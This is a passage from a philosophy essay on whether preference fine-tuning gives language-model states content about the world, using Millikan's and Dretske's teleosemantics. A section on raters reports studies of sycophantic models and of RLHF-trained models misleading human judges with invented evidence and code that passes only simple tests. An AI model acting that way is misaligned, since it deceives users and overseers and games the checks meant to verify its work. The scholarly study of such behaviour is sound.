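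A defender of the paper can reply that the raters' aims don't matter. In teleosemantics, the relevant effects are those that explain why something persisted, and the updates followed the raters' choices whatever their aims were. This seems right about the updates. But it also means that the case for beliefs has to rest on those choices, including the ones the raters got wrong.

Beliefs are not text, either. A rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital thinks so whether or not she ever writes it down. A state with the function of tracking her belief would therefore have a world-involving function, since its success would depend on something outside language, namely what she thinks. It would be about people and not about Australia. So the paper's conclusion leaves room for the claim that fine-tuning gives some states content about more than text. It conflicts with the more ambitious claim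 that those states are about the cities, uranium and other things that people have beliefs about. (Which of these a single state represents is a further question.)

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can have cognitive abilities that are relevant to the world without being directed at it, at least in the case of understanding. This is easy to accept for a simple ability like answering questions about capitals, since a model that followed the beliefs of well-informed people would do very well at it. If the paper is right, good answers are not much evidence that a model's states are about the things its answers describe.

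### Raters as instruments

We could defend the role of truth by comparing raters to instruments. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention instruments and testimony as indirect sources of our own information about the world. They are discussing how information reaches a model, but we could say something similar about selection. Developers use raters to find out which answers are true, and they keep using them because raters are usually right.

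If a factory calibrates cheap thermometers against an expensive one that reads half a degree too high, the cheap ones will read half a degree too high as well. We would say they measure the temperature slightly wrongly, not that they correctly measure the expensive thermometer's reading. Similarly, a model that learned "Sydney" from a mistaken rater would be wrong about Australia rather than right about the rater's opinion.

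The reply also reveals a weakness in the argument that the model's states are about raters' beliefs. Suppose that in five of the thousand comparisons, the rater believes the true answer but clicks on the wrong one. Then the true answers win 895 comparisons, the answers that raters believe win 995, and the answers they click on win all 1,000. If the states are about beliefs rather than truth because beliefs fit the rewards better, then for the same reason they should be about clicks rather than beliefs, and in RLHF about the reward model's scores rather than clicks. Hardly anyone wants to say that the model's states are about clicks, so a better fit with the rewards cannot be enough to determine what they are about.

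We could stop at beliefs by requiring that selection be for something the model's states could have tracked. They could have tracked a common misconception, but not a random slip of the mouse. This requirement seems reasonable, and it also means that raters' scattered mistakes don't count against selection for truth, since no state could have tracked those either.

Truth also differs from the green paint. Painting a ball green does nothing to make it small, but Canberra's being the capital is a large part of why most informed people believe it is. If another city had been the capital, they would have believed that instead and made different choices, and the updates would have been different. So truth helps to explain why the true answers won, though it does so through people's beliefs. Natural selection works through intermediate steps too. Catching a fly helps a frog to survive only because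 food then reaches its gut.

But the reply omits a difference between the two cases. A pellet with no food value does the frog no good, however much it looks like a fly, whereas a false answer that the rater believes gets the same reward as a true one. The closest parallel for the frog would be a pellet as nourishing as a fly, which we would probably call food. By the same reasoning, a false answer that satisfies the rater would count as a success by the standard that training applied.

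To treat these cases as failures, the defender needs a standard other than the reward. Developers could provide one by testing raters on questions with known answers and dropping those who do badly, which would select raters for being right. But it would not follow that the model's states have the same function as the raters. Our judgement about the cheap thermometers may only reflect what people make thermometers for, and the argument from fine-tuning was meant to establish a function that does not come from people's purposes.

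Comparing raters to instruments works well when their beliefs vary with the facts and their mistakes are scattered. In those cases, it seems fair to say that training selects for truth by way of the raters' beliefs. The comparison works badly when nearly all raters share a mistake. If they all thought Sydney was Australia's capital, their preferences between answers to that question would push the model away from the truth. Any pressure towards the right answer would have to come from elsewhere, such as questions about other countries whose capitals the raters did know.

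### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Even a rater who knows all the facts may choose an answer for reasons other than its truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe developers choosing prompts that are likely to bring out unwanted answers. Some are morally sensitive, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, while others are factual questions with only one true answer. Hofweber and colleagues add that feedback can reward an answer for being concise or elegant, as well as for being helpful or truthful.

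Whether an answer is helpful usually depends on how the world is. Someone who asks where to fly to see the Australian parliament needs to know where the parliament is and which flights are available. "Fly to Sydney and take the train to Canberra" might help more than "Canberra", though both could be part of a truthful reply. A list of true facts about Australian railways might not help at all. So helpfulness is a candidate for a world-involving function in its own right, distinct from truth.

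The rater does not go on the trip, however. She has to judge whether the answer would help, so the reward again depends on her beliefs. These beliefs may be harder to correct than her beliefs about capitals, because she can look up the capital of Australia but will probably never find out whether the traveller got to see the parliament. Asking the traveller after the trip would bring training closer to selecting for actual helpfulness.

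Training for harmlessness can select against true answers, since raters should prefer a refusal to correct instructions for building a bomb. Whether the instructions would do harm depends partly on whether they work, but no rater will test them. If raters reject working and useless instructions alike, training selects against answers that look dangerous, and whether the chemistry is correct makes no difference to the updates. If raters' judgements of danger are usually right, the function still concerns something outside the text, but it is less closely connected with the facts than the word "harmless" suggests.

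Training can still select for truth as well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the two answers differ in truth in only 300 of 1,000 comparisons, and that tone or usefulness decides the other 700. The 300 could consistently reinforce a state that tracks capitals, while the other 700 don't reinforce it but could reinforce a state that affects tone. Different states can therefore have different functions, just as evolution selected frogs' hearts for pumping and their tongues for catching food.

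Selection for truth can survive some comparisons in which the criteria conflict, but it weakens as their number grows. If raters often prefer a friendly false answer to a curt true one, updates that improve the model's tone will also make it less accurate.

A single broader description might cover all the criteria. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats language models as models in roughly the scientific sense. He argues that they represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions and do not directly represent the world through language. Their makers construct this class, and people mostly use the models to generate fictitious members of it. On this view, "Canberra" would be a made-up example of an answer the makers consider appropriate.

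Ruyant asks about the whole model and how people use it, so his answer does not settle what function an internal state has. Saying that fine-tuning selects for appropriate answers would also leave the main question open, because if the makers count only true answers to factual questions as appropriate, fine-tuning selects partly for true answers.

Cojocariu's standard of linguistic adequacy is narrower, but "Canberra" and "Sydney" are equally adequate as English. When a rater who knows Australia's capital prefers "Canberra", she does so because Canberra is the capital.

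### When the answer changes the rater's mind

In the thousand comparisons, each rater knew what she believed before she read the answers. In practice, an answer can change a rater's mind, or she may prefer it because she finds it flattering. The answer she approves can then conflict with her prior beliefs as well as with the facts.

A prompt can also reveal what its writer believes. In the version with scattered mistakes, a model could not fit its answer to the individual rater's beliefs because it had no information about who would judge the answer. But a prompt might say, "I think it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?" If the writer also rates the answer, a model that agrees with her may get a higher rating than one that corrects her. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter the user *sycophancy*.

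*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence from tests of five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, one assistant's accuracy fell by as much as 27%. The assistants also often apologised for correct answers when a user merely asked whether they were sure.

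Such behaviour does not by itself show what training selected for, since a model with the function of giving true answers could still fail in this way. The study's analysis of the preferences used in training is more relevant. Sharma and colleagues took about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness, had a language model label how the answers in each pair differed, and tested which differences predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors, but people were also more likely to choose truthful answers. Training on these preferences therefore seems to have selected for both agreement and truthfulness, which would conflict whenever the user was wrong.

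Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the effects of RLHF when raters have difficulty checking answers. They trained models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programming problems. Some models learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and others wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

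This is the clearest of these cases of selection for approval without selection for truth. The answers gave people false beliefs they did not already hold, and those beliefs then led to the reward, with little influence from the facts. But the tasks were hard and people had little time, so the result does not show that the same thing happens with questions a rater can look up in seconds, such as the capital of Australia.

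In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer. Users presumably like many answers because they are correct, but they aren't asked to consider accuracy and may never check it.

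The three cases differ in what the raters knew and what they were asked to judge. In one sense preference fine-tuning always selects for approval, because an answer that raters do not prefer gets no reward, but it can also select for truth, depending on why they prefer an answer. When a rater can check an answer and has been told to do so, its truth is often part of the reason she prefers it. If she has no way to check, a convincing answer will do just as well as a true one. The defender of the argument therefore needs raters who were told to judge accuracy and were able to judge it on the subject in question.

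### Model raters and automatic checks

When a language model replaces the rater, the chain from fact to update gets longer. The rating model's judgement depends on the text it learned from and on the people whose choices shaped its fine-tuning, so the fact about Australia can affect the new model only through those people's beliefs and two rounds of training.

Using a single model as the rater can also make errors in the ratings more consistent. If one person in ten thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, the other nine will outvote her. But if a rater model makes the same mistake, it may choose "Sydney" nearly every time, and the model in training can learn to give that answer. A rater model may also identify more capitals correctly than most people would, and developers can let it look up answers. A longer chain can therefore be more accurate than a shorter one, even though it has more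 steps where errors can occur.

Automatic checks can shorten the chain. If a model writes a program to sort lists, a computer can run it and check whether a list comes out in order. The result depends on what the program does, whether or not anyone believes it works. But people still choose the tests, and a program that passes them all may fail on other lists, so training may select for passing the tests rather than for sorting correctly.

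A computer can't check the capital of Australia in this way. It can only compare the model's answer with a stored one, which someone had to write down or copy from another source. If that person thought the capital was Sydney, training would reward "Sydney". The fact still affects training only through a person's belief, as it does with a human rater. But the stored answer was fixed before the model replied, so flattering or persuasive replies can't change it.

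## Millikan's theory and the consumers of a model's internal states

Raters, reward models and stored answers all act on a model's answers. On Millikan's theory, however, the content of an internal state depends on what uses that state. The state K, for example, is active when a question names a capital city, and it makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" To find out what K represents, we have to identify the mechanism that responds to K, what that mechanism is supposed to do, and what had to be true for it to succeed in the past.

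### Producers and consumers

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Millikan gives the example of a hen calling her chicks to food. Millikan assumes that selection kept the call only because it gets the chicks to come and eat. Coming to the hen feeds a chick only if there is food where she is. So the call represents that there is food there, and a call made where there is no food is false.

The hen is the producer of this representation and the chicks are its consumers. In other cases, the producer and consumer are mechanisms inside one animal. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the two evolve as cooperative devices, and each can do its job only if the other does. The calls would have benefited neither hens nor chicks if hens had called at random or chicks had never come.

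Food at the spot is what Millikan calls a Normal condition for the chicks' response. A Normal condition helps explain how a mechanism performed its function when it did, and it need not be the usual condition. Millikan points out that we may blink uselessly many times for each blink that keeps something out of the eye. The reflex persisted because of the few useful blinks, so we look only at those to find its Normal conditions.

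### Mapping rules

A chick needs air and working legs as well as food to eat when called, but the call does not represent the air or the legs. Another of Millikan's examples, the honeybee's dance, shows how her theory separates the content from the other Normal conditions.

A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the bees that follow the dance fly out to look for the nectar. The angle between the dance and the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun. Shea (2013) explains in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* that if the dance turns by 10 degrees, the location it represents turns by 10 degrees too. Millikan requires this kind of systematic correspondence, which she calls a mapping rule. The followers need air whatever the angle of the dance, but where the nectar must be for them to find it depends on the angle. So the dance represents the location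 of the nectar.

The rule is general, so it also covers new cases. Perhaps no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees, but such a dance would still represent nectar at 84 degrees from the sun.

Mapping rules are easy to find, and Shea argues that the mere existence of one explains nothing. In his simplified example, the distance to the nectar is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles in the dance, so one waggle stands for 300 metres, two for 150 and three for 100. There are 120 ways to pair five dances with five distances. If the followers had evolved to fly 75 metres after one waggle, 300 after two and 60 after three, and the dancers had usually danced to match, the dances would have represented those distances instead. Shea concludes that how the consumers evolved to respond determines which pairing is the right one.

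The jumbled pairing would work for the dances on the list, but it would give no content to a dance of six waggles, whereas the formula assigns that dance 50 metres. Two language models could differ in the same way. If one had stored each country's capital separately, each stored item might have content, but nothing would carry over to a country the model had not come across in training.

### Describing and directing

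Millikan borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to distinguish two kinds of representation. The same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list does not match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when it is a shopping list and in the list when it is an inventory. The shopping list is directive, because it represents what to do, while the inventory is descriptive, because it represents what is the case.

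The hen's call is both descriptive and directive. Millikan translates its descriptive content as "here's food now" and its directive content as "come here now and eat!" She calls such representations pushmi-pullyus, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. She thinks they are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directions. To use a pure description, an animal must combine it with a goal, which takes some ability to make inferences. A chick does not need that ability to run towards a call.

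Human beliefs are pure descriptions. Millikan's example is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief can help her stay dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. These uses have little in common except that each works properly only if the umbrella is there.

A state that only makes a model answer "Canberra" to one question would be more like the hen's call, since it would both describe something and direct the model to produce a word. If the model also used the state to plan a trip to the Australian parliament and to correct someone who said the capital was Sydney, the state would be more like the umbrella belief.

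### Use instead of information

The argument from fine-tuning, as Coelho Mollo and Millière put it, does not fit Millikan's theory. They say that an internal state is about something if selection kept it *for carrying information* about that thing. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, Millikan denies that carrying information can be a function. A function is an effect that a thing has, but whether a state carries information depends on how it was caused, not on its effects.

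We can avoid this by rewording the premise to say that training kept the mechanisms that use K because using K led to success, and that using K did so when, and because, the city was a capital. This replaces the claim that training selected K for carrying information about capitals.

The rewording also affects the premise that text carries second-hand information about the world. Shea proposed adding a requirement that simple representations carry information about what they represent. In reply, Millikan says that her account fixes content only by the conditions for successful use and bypasses "causal or informational inputs". Without Shea's requirement, the information in the text only explains how the model activates K for the right cities, and is not part of what makes K about capitals. What K is about then depends almost entirely on who or what the consumer is.

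### Later layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer takes in activations from earlier layers and passes on altered ones. The obvious consumers of a state are the layers after it.

Training shapes the layers that use a state together with the layers that produce it. Suppose a model is asked whether a city is a capital. An early layer gives a state the value u for a capital and −u for any other city, and a later layer multiplies this value by w to get the "yes" logit, with the "no" logit fixed at zero. The right answer gets the higher logit whenever u and w have the same sign. Since both can be negative, a positive value could stand for a capital or for any other city, depending on how the later layer uses it.

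Now let u be 0.5 and w be −0.1, so that the signs differ. Asked whether Canberra is a capital, the model says "yes" with probability sigmoid(−0.05), or about 0.49. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the gradients are

for w: 0.49 × 0.51 × 0.5 ≈ +0.125

for u: 0.49 × 0.51 × (−0.1) ≈ −0.025

The later layer changes five times as fast as the early one, so w soon becomes positive, and from then on each update increases both u and w. If u had started at 0.1 and w at −0.5, the early layer would have changed faster, and both numbers would have ended up negative. This looks much like how dancing bees and their followers adapted to each other. It also supports Shea's point about consumers, because we cannot tell what a positive value represents until we know how the later layer responds to it.

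The function of the later layers is to make certain tokens more probable. In pretraining these are the tokens people wrote, and in preference fine-tuning they are the tokens in preferred answers. K therefore represents whatever condition explains why the later layers' response to K succeeded.

This condition need not be something trivial about the next layer. On Millikan's view, a state in an early layer can have content that depends on what happens at the end of the chain, even if many layers come in between. The bees have a similar chain. There is evidence that the dance makes a bee mark the nectar on an inner map of its surroundings before it flies. Millikan does not conclude that the dance is only about the map. If a representation's immediate job is just to produce another representation that both describes and directs, she thinks it reasonable to treat the first as the same kind of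 representation.

Which parts of a network use a given state is an empirical question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that if consumers matter to content, we need research that takes a network apart to find out which components interact.

### The step that picks the next token

When a model writes an answer, the last layer produces a probability for every token, and a short program then picks one, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities. This program uses the model's final state, but it is a poor candidate for a consumer in Millikan's sense.

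The adaptation runs only one way, because developers write the program and training does not change it. The program also takes no part in pretraining or in DPO, where the tokens come from existing text or stored answers. It contributes to the history that is supposed to give states their functions only when a model learns from its own answers, as in RLHF.

The program's job is to pick tokens at the specified rates. It can do this equally well whether the most likely token is "Canberra" or "Sydney", and whichever city is Australia's capital. The only content that follows is directive, roughly "produce 'Canberra' 60% of the time", so nothing in that job would make a state wrong about Australia or anything else.

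### The reward model

In RLHF, the reward model is next to respond to an answer. It receives only text, so it is at best a consumer of the language model's answers, not of its internal states. Developers usually train the reward model first and keep it fixed while the language model changes, so the adaptation is again one-way. DPO has no separate reward model.

Even without these differences, the reward model's function would be the wrong kind to give the language model's states content about the world. A chick that comes to a false call does not get fed, so its success depends on the call being true. A reward model's job is to predict what raters prefer, and it can do this just as well when an answer is false, as when it gives "Sydney" a low score.

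Reward models and raters are like a farmer who keeps only the hens whose calls lead chicks to food. The farmer affects which calls persist, but the chicks use them. Reward models and raters likewise help determine what training selects for, and so what function the later layers acquire, but they are not consumers of the states whose content is in question.

### The user

Someone who wants to visit the Australian parliament asks a model for the capital, reads "Canberra" and books a flight. The trip fails if the answer is false, so this person, unlike the reward model, needs the world to be a certain way in order to succeed. The traveller uses a sentence rather than an internal state, but the example of the bee's map suggests that this is not a serious obstacle. If K's job is to help produce a sentence that guides people's actions, the condition for those actions to succeed could be K's content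 too.

It is less clear whether users and models shaped each other. Millikan thinks that speakers and hearers shape each other. People make statements partly because hearers tend to believe them, and hearers go on believing statements because enough of them are true. She says that no one could learn a language if too many of the sentences they heard were false. She concludes that the function of a declarative sentence is to produce true beliefs in hearers.

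Something similar might happen with chatbots. People who keep getting false answers may stop asking, and a company losing users may change its model. But this feedback is slow and applies to the model as a whole, so it does little to favour K over the model's other internal states. In ordinary fine-tuning, updates depend on the choices of raters, who do not take the trip. If developers asked travellers whether they had found the parliament and trained the model on the replies, users would be much closer to consumers in Millikan's sense.

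Bees that follow a dance use it to find nectar, and their success in doing so is why the dance and the response to it persisted. In language models, the later layers have the right kind of selection history, but the user is the one whose task depends on how things are in the world.

### Word embeddings

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026) applies a consumer-based theory of this kind to one algorithm for producing embeddings, the vectors a network uses to stand for words. According to Umeå University's announcement of a talk on the project, the algorithm is Word2Vec, a relatively simple one from 2013. Word2Vec involves no fine-tuning and has no attention heads, the components that let newer models adjust a word's vector to the surrounding text.

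In one version of Word2Vec, a small network predicts which words occur near a given word. One set of parameters turns the word into its embedding, and another turns the embedding into probabilities for the neighbouring words. Training adjusts the two sets together, so they make a natural producer and consumer. The consumer predicts well only if the embedding fits the contexts in which people use the word.

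Grindrod mentions a result by Levy and Goldberg that makes this more exact. They showed that the embeddings implicitly encode a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the probability of finding the words w and c together, and P(w) and P(c) are the probabilities of finding each of them. If the words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, the PMI is 0. Suppose "parliament" occurs near "Canberra" 20 times as often as it would by chance, and near "Sydney" twice as often. The PMI is then log 20, or about 3.0, for "Canberra" and log 2, or about 0.7, for "Sydney". The PMI is higher for "Canberra" because the parliament is there, but if the parliament moved and people went on writing as before, both figures would stay the same, and the embeddings would predict nearby words just as well.

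This fits Mallory's conclusion that embeddings are pushmi-pullyus and that, on their descriptive side, they represent which contexts a word occurs in. Their directive side would presumably be to make certain neighbouring words probable. Mallory also argues that they meet Millikan's requirement of systematic mapping, because changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they represent. A well-known example, which Grindrod describes, is that the step from "man" to "woman" has roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen". On Mallory's analysis, what changes at each step is the contexts, for instance whether "he" or "she" is likely to be nearby. (Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, so a single direction might represent something else.)

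The analysis is convincing for Word2Vec, which gives each word a single embedding for all its uses. The network cannot use a sentence to work out what is happening in a story, and it gains nothing by tracking a fact that would help only with the next paragraph. The Othello results suggest that a modern language model can use a sentence in this way and can benefit from tracking such facts. Mallory's conclusion is therefore a reasonable starting point for a pretrained model's states, but some of those states may have content about more than the contexts in which words appear.

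### What fine-tuning would change

Preference fine-tuning could change what counts as success for K and the later layers while leaving them much as they were. When most writers get a country's capital wrong, pretraining favours later layers that rely on the usual wording, but fine-tuning by raters who check the facts favours layers that rely on K. Facts about which contexts words appear in cannot explain why relying on K then succeeds, because the raters preferred other answers to the ones that fitted those contexts.

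On Millikan's theory, that is a good reason to think fine-tuning can extend a state's content beyond text. But such questions may be a tiny part of the model's history. K might have helped predict text billions of times in pretraining but affected only a few thousand comparisons in fine-tuning.

The numbers alone don't settle the matter because, as the example of blinking shows, a small proportion of cases can explain why something persisted. We need to know whether the comparisons affected how the later layers use K. If pretraining had already fixed this use and fine-tuning did not change it, the pretraining text explains why they use K. If the layers came to rely on K because it picked out the preferred answers when the usual wording did not, the comparisons are part of the explanation.

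Fine-tuning also need not change every state in the same way. The embedding of "Canberra" could still represent the contexts in which the word appears, while K, several layers later, came to represent something about the city.

### Words that continue a public practice

Grindrod thinks we can explain why a model's words are meaningful without deciding what any of its internal states represent. He contrasts language models with an ant that traces the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand. The ant's line means nothing, because its resemblance to a sentence is a coincidence.

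Grindrod bases his argument on Millikan's account of public language. People keep copying words and grammatical forms from one another because these serve what Millikan calls a stabilising function, which gives both speaker and hearer a reason to continue the practice. A use of a word is meaningful because it belongs to a lineage of copied uses, and the speaker need not be in any special mental state at the time. A language model learns from a record of people using words for these purposes, and Grindrod claims that it continues the lineage when it writes "Canberra".

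Grindrod does not want to include every program that produces words. A bigram model picks each word using only the word before it, so it would continue "The capital of Australia is" and "The nicest beach in Sydney is" in the same way. A word's function therefore explains very little about why a bigram model produces it. Grindrod argues that the function does help explain why a language model produces a word, because the model has picked up on the factors that led people to use it.

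This may not make the difference. A photocopy of a letter is as meaningful as the letter, even though a photocopier does not analyse anything. If belonging to a lineage is enough for meaning, a bigram model's words may be meaningful too. Otherwise, Grindrod needs to say how much of the explanation the word's function has to provide. He acknowledges that the function plays a different part in the explanation for a model than for a person.

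One difference between speakers and a pretrained model is that speakers, on Millikan's account, repeat a form because they want the effect it has had on hearers. The model produces "Canberra" because people wrote it, so hearers help explain its output only through their influence on those writers. Preference fine-tuning gives hearers a more direct role, because raters' reactions to the model's answers affect which words it later produces. Fine-tuning therefore strengthens Grindrod's argument, although he considers the procedure marginal.

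Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Gareth Evans's work on names. Evans also speaks of producers and consumers, but for him they are two kinds of speaker. Producers of a naming practice can recognise the thing named and add new information about it, while consumers only use the information that others have supplied. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. This fits the intuition that the models depend on us for their connection with the world, without implying that their words are empty.

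Others disagree. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues for the conclusion in its title while accepting that a linguistic community's conventions determine what an expression literally means. So a shared public language does not settle the dispute, because it leaves open what makes a particular output a use of that language. Some philosophers think the speaker must have a certain intention. Saul Kripke, for example, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to refer to whatever earlier speakers referred to with it. Grindrod relies on theories that do not require such intentions, and admits that words like "that", whose reference often seems to depend on what the speaker has in mind, need more work.

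If Grindrod is right, a model that writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has produced a false sentence about Australia, even if its internal states represent only patterns of text. But the states that produced the sentence don't acquire its meaning. A printing press can also print false sentences about Australia, and no state of its rollers is about Australia. The argument from fine-tuning needs a standard of error for the model's internal states, and Grindrod's argument provides one only for the output.

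### The job of the later layers

Of the four candidate consumers, only the later layers both use a model's internal states and developed together with the mechanisms that produce them. So Millikan's theory gives good reason to think that some of a language model's internal states have content. After pretraining, that content may often concern only text. Fine-tuning can extend it to things outside text if raters reward answers that go against the usual wording and the later layers come to rely on a state for that reason.

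Whether the state is then about Australia depends on what we assume the later layers are supposed to do. If their function is to produce true answers, they need K to match which cities are capitals, and K is wrong if it is active for Sydney. If their function is to produce answers that raters prefer, they need K to match only which cities raters take to be capitals.

In a passage that Shea quotes from her 1984 book, Millikan asks for the "most proximate" Normal explanation of the consumer's success, meaning the one closest to the consumer. This seems to favour an explanation that cites the raters' choices, which come between the facts and the reward. But we can't apply her test until we know what counts as success, and that is disputed for the later layers. Animals raise a version of the same problem, as the disagreement over what the frog's state represents shows. A defender of the argument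 has to show that training gave these layers the function of getting the facts right, and not just of winning comparisons.

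## Dretske's theory and learning to use what a state indicates

While Millikan starts from what the users of a state need in order to succeed, Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) starts from what the state already depends on and asks how learning puts that dependence to use. Dretske is therefore closer to Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose premise about carrying information had to be reworded to fit Millikan's theory.

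An indicator is a state that depends reliably on some condition. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, gives the examples of fuel gauges, doorbells and compasses. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, add tree rings. If the fifth ring in a trunk is the widest, it indicates that the tree grew most in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate that the year was wet. So one state can indicate several things. It can't misrepresent any of them, because a state indicates only what is actually so.

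Learning makes error possible. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. From the start, some state in its brain indicates the light but doesn't make the rat press anything. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. After enough repetitions, the state causes the pressing. In Dretske's terms, learning has *recruited* the state as a cause of movement because of what it indicates. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and so represents it.

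Richardson illustrates error with a cat that learned as a kitten to run to her dish at the sound of food pouring into it. If the sound of pouring marbles later causes the same internal state that food did, the state is wrong, because learning recruited it for indicating food. Without that history, it would just be a state that two different sounds can cause.

### Triggering and structuring causes

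Lockery and Stich imagine a house where the garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and the motor starts. The rise in temperature is the *triggering* cause, which explains why the door opened just then. The *structuring* cause is whatever led to the thermostat being wired to the garage door and not the furnace, perhaps the owner's wish to cool the house or let the dog out.

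Dretske (2004) uses the distinction in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* to argue that facts about representation can help explain behaviour even though biological events trigger it. A similar argument applies to a language model. When someone asks "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", the words activate K, and K makes "yes" more probable. An engineer could trace every multiplication without mentioning Australia, but the trace would not explain why K favours "yes" and not "no". Training explains that, and if K gained its influence because it was active for capitals, its relation to capitals is part of the explanation.

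Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that a state's content can't explain why learning recruited it, because the state has no content until it has been recruited. Learning recruited the state because of what it *had indicated*. This objection seems right, and it is a problem for Dretske's larger aim of showing how people's reasons explain what they do. It is less of a problem for the argument from fine-tuning, which only needs K to have content.

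### Learned, inherited and assigned functions

Dretske held that beliefs require learning in the individual. Evolution can connect an indicator to a movement too, as it did in the frog, but he argued that natural selection only explains why there are frogs with this wiring. It doesn't explain why one particular frog's state makes it snap, which is a matter of that frog's genes and development. Similarly, if a choir admits only people who can sing in tune, the auditions explain why everyone in the choir sings in tune, but not why any one member does. In the rat's case, the link between light and food changed that rat's own brain. (Dretske later allowed that natural selection can give sensory states the function of carrying information, but he still reserved belief for learning.)

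A language model meets Dretske's learning requirement better than a frog does, because training changed the parameters that now produce the model's answers. Companies run many copies of a trained model, and most copies never went through training themselves. But the copied parameters are the result of learning, whereas frogs did not inherit snapping from ancestors that had learned it.

Dretske treated instruments differently. An engineer connected the strip in a thermostat to the furnace because the strip indicates the temperature. Lockery and Stich point out that this case has the same pattern as the rat's, except that a person made the connection. The strip's function comes from the engineer's beliefs and purposes, which already have content, so a theory of where content comes from must also explain how they got it.

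### Indicators from pretraining, recruitment from fine-tuning

In Dretske's terms, pretraining gives a model indicators, and preference fine-tuning recruits some of them to control its answers. Pretraining might leave a model with a state like K, which is active for capitals but has little influence on its answers to direct questions. Raters then reward correct answers, and K's connection to "yes" strengthens because K was active when "yes" was rewarded.

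This reading helps with the worry that fine-tuning comes too late and changes too little to give functions to states it did not create, because recruitment always works on states that already exist. The food in the cage, for example, gave a new function to a visual state the rat already had.

DPO also fits better than one might expect. Lockery and Stich compare the rat with Pavlov's dog, which got meat powder after a bell whatever it did, and they take Dretske's analysis to cover both kinds of learning. DPO resembles the dog's case in that the model learns from stored answers and doesn't have to try anything first. (The comparison is loose. The dog could only learn a response that the meat already produced, such as salivating, while DPO can strengthen any answer in the stored pairs.)

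The two stages overlap more than this suggests. A pretrained model already writes text, so pretraining must have recruited some of its states too. K may already have the function of indicating which words are likely before fine-tuning begins, like a rat that has learned about the same light in a different cage. Dretske's theory can allow K a second function, since one state can indicate several things. K could then be correct according to one function but incorrect according to the other.

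Ludwig also objects that one state can have many uses. Someone who believes you have insulted them may answer back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. If a belief gets its content by being recruited for one movement, that content can't explain the others. Dretske could say that learning recruits the state for a flexible role, but Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could do this. Gradient training suggests that it can, because the update to K's connections depends on what else is active. K can therefore come to make "yes" more likely after one question and "Canberra" more likely after another.

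Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account suits animal learning but misses necessary features of human thought. If they are right, a theory that counts K as a representation makes it comparable to the rat's state rather than to a person's belief about Australia.

### Old text and present facts

The rat's state depends on a light in front of it, whereas K depends on the words of a question and on parameters fixed earlier using still older text. If Australia's capital moved, K would still respond to "Canberra", as in the Warsaw and Kraków case. One might conclude that K indicates nothing about Australia as it is now.

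But what a state indicates can be in the past, as with tree rings. K could indicate which cities were capitals when people wrote the text. Countries rarely change their capitals, so K will also match the present facts in almost every case.

If training had recruited K to indicate which cities are capitals, K would be wrong about Canberra after Australia moved its capital elsewhere. K would keep its function even when it stopped indicating, as a fuel gauge does when its needle sticks.

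A delay can't by itself prevent a state from being about the present, although a delay of years makes mistakes more likely. An opponent could object that K only ever indicated which cities *had been* capitals at the time of writing, and so is still right. If no capital moved between the writing and the fine-tuning, the history is consistent with K indicating either past or current capitals. But the rat's history is ambiguous in the same way, because its state occurs a fraction of a second after the light reaches its eye, and nobody concludes that the state is only about the past.

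### How reliable an indicator has to be

Ludwig gives Dretske's standard as a probability of one. A state indicates that something is F only if, given the state and certain fixed background conditions, it is certain to be F. Text contains errors, and K will have picked some of them up. Suppose there are 1,000 cities, of which 190 are capitals, and K is active for 200 of them, including 180 of the capitals. The probability that a city is a capital, given that K is active, is then

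180 / 200 = 0.9

so K doesn't indicate capitals at all. It might come closer to the standard for a different property, such as being a city that people often call a capital, because that is what the text records directly. A strict standard therefore tends to favour content about text.

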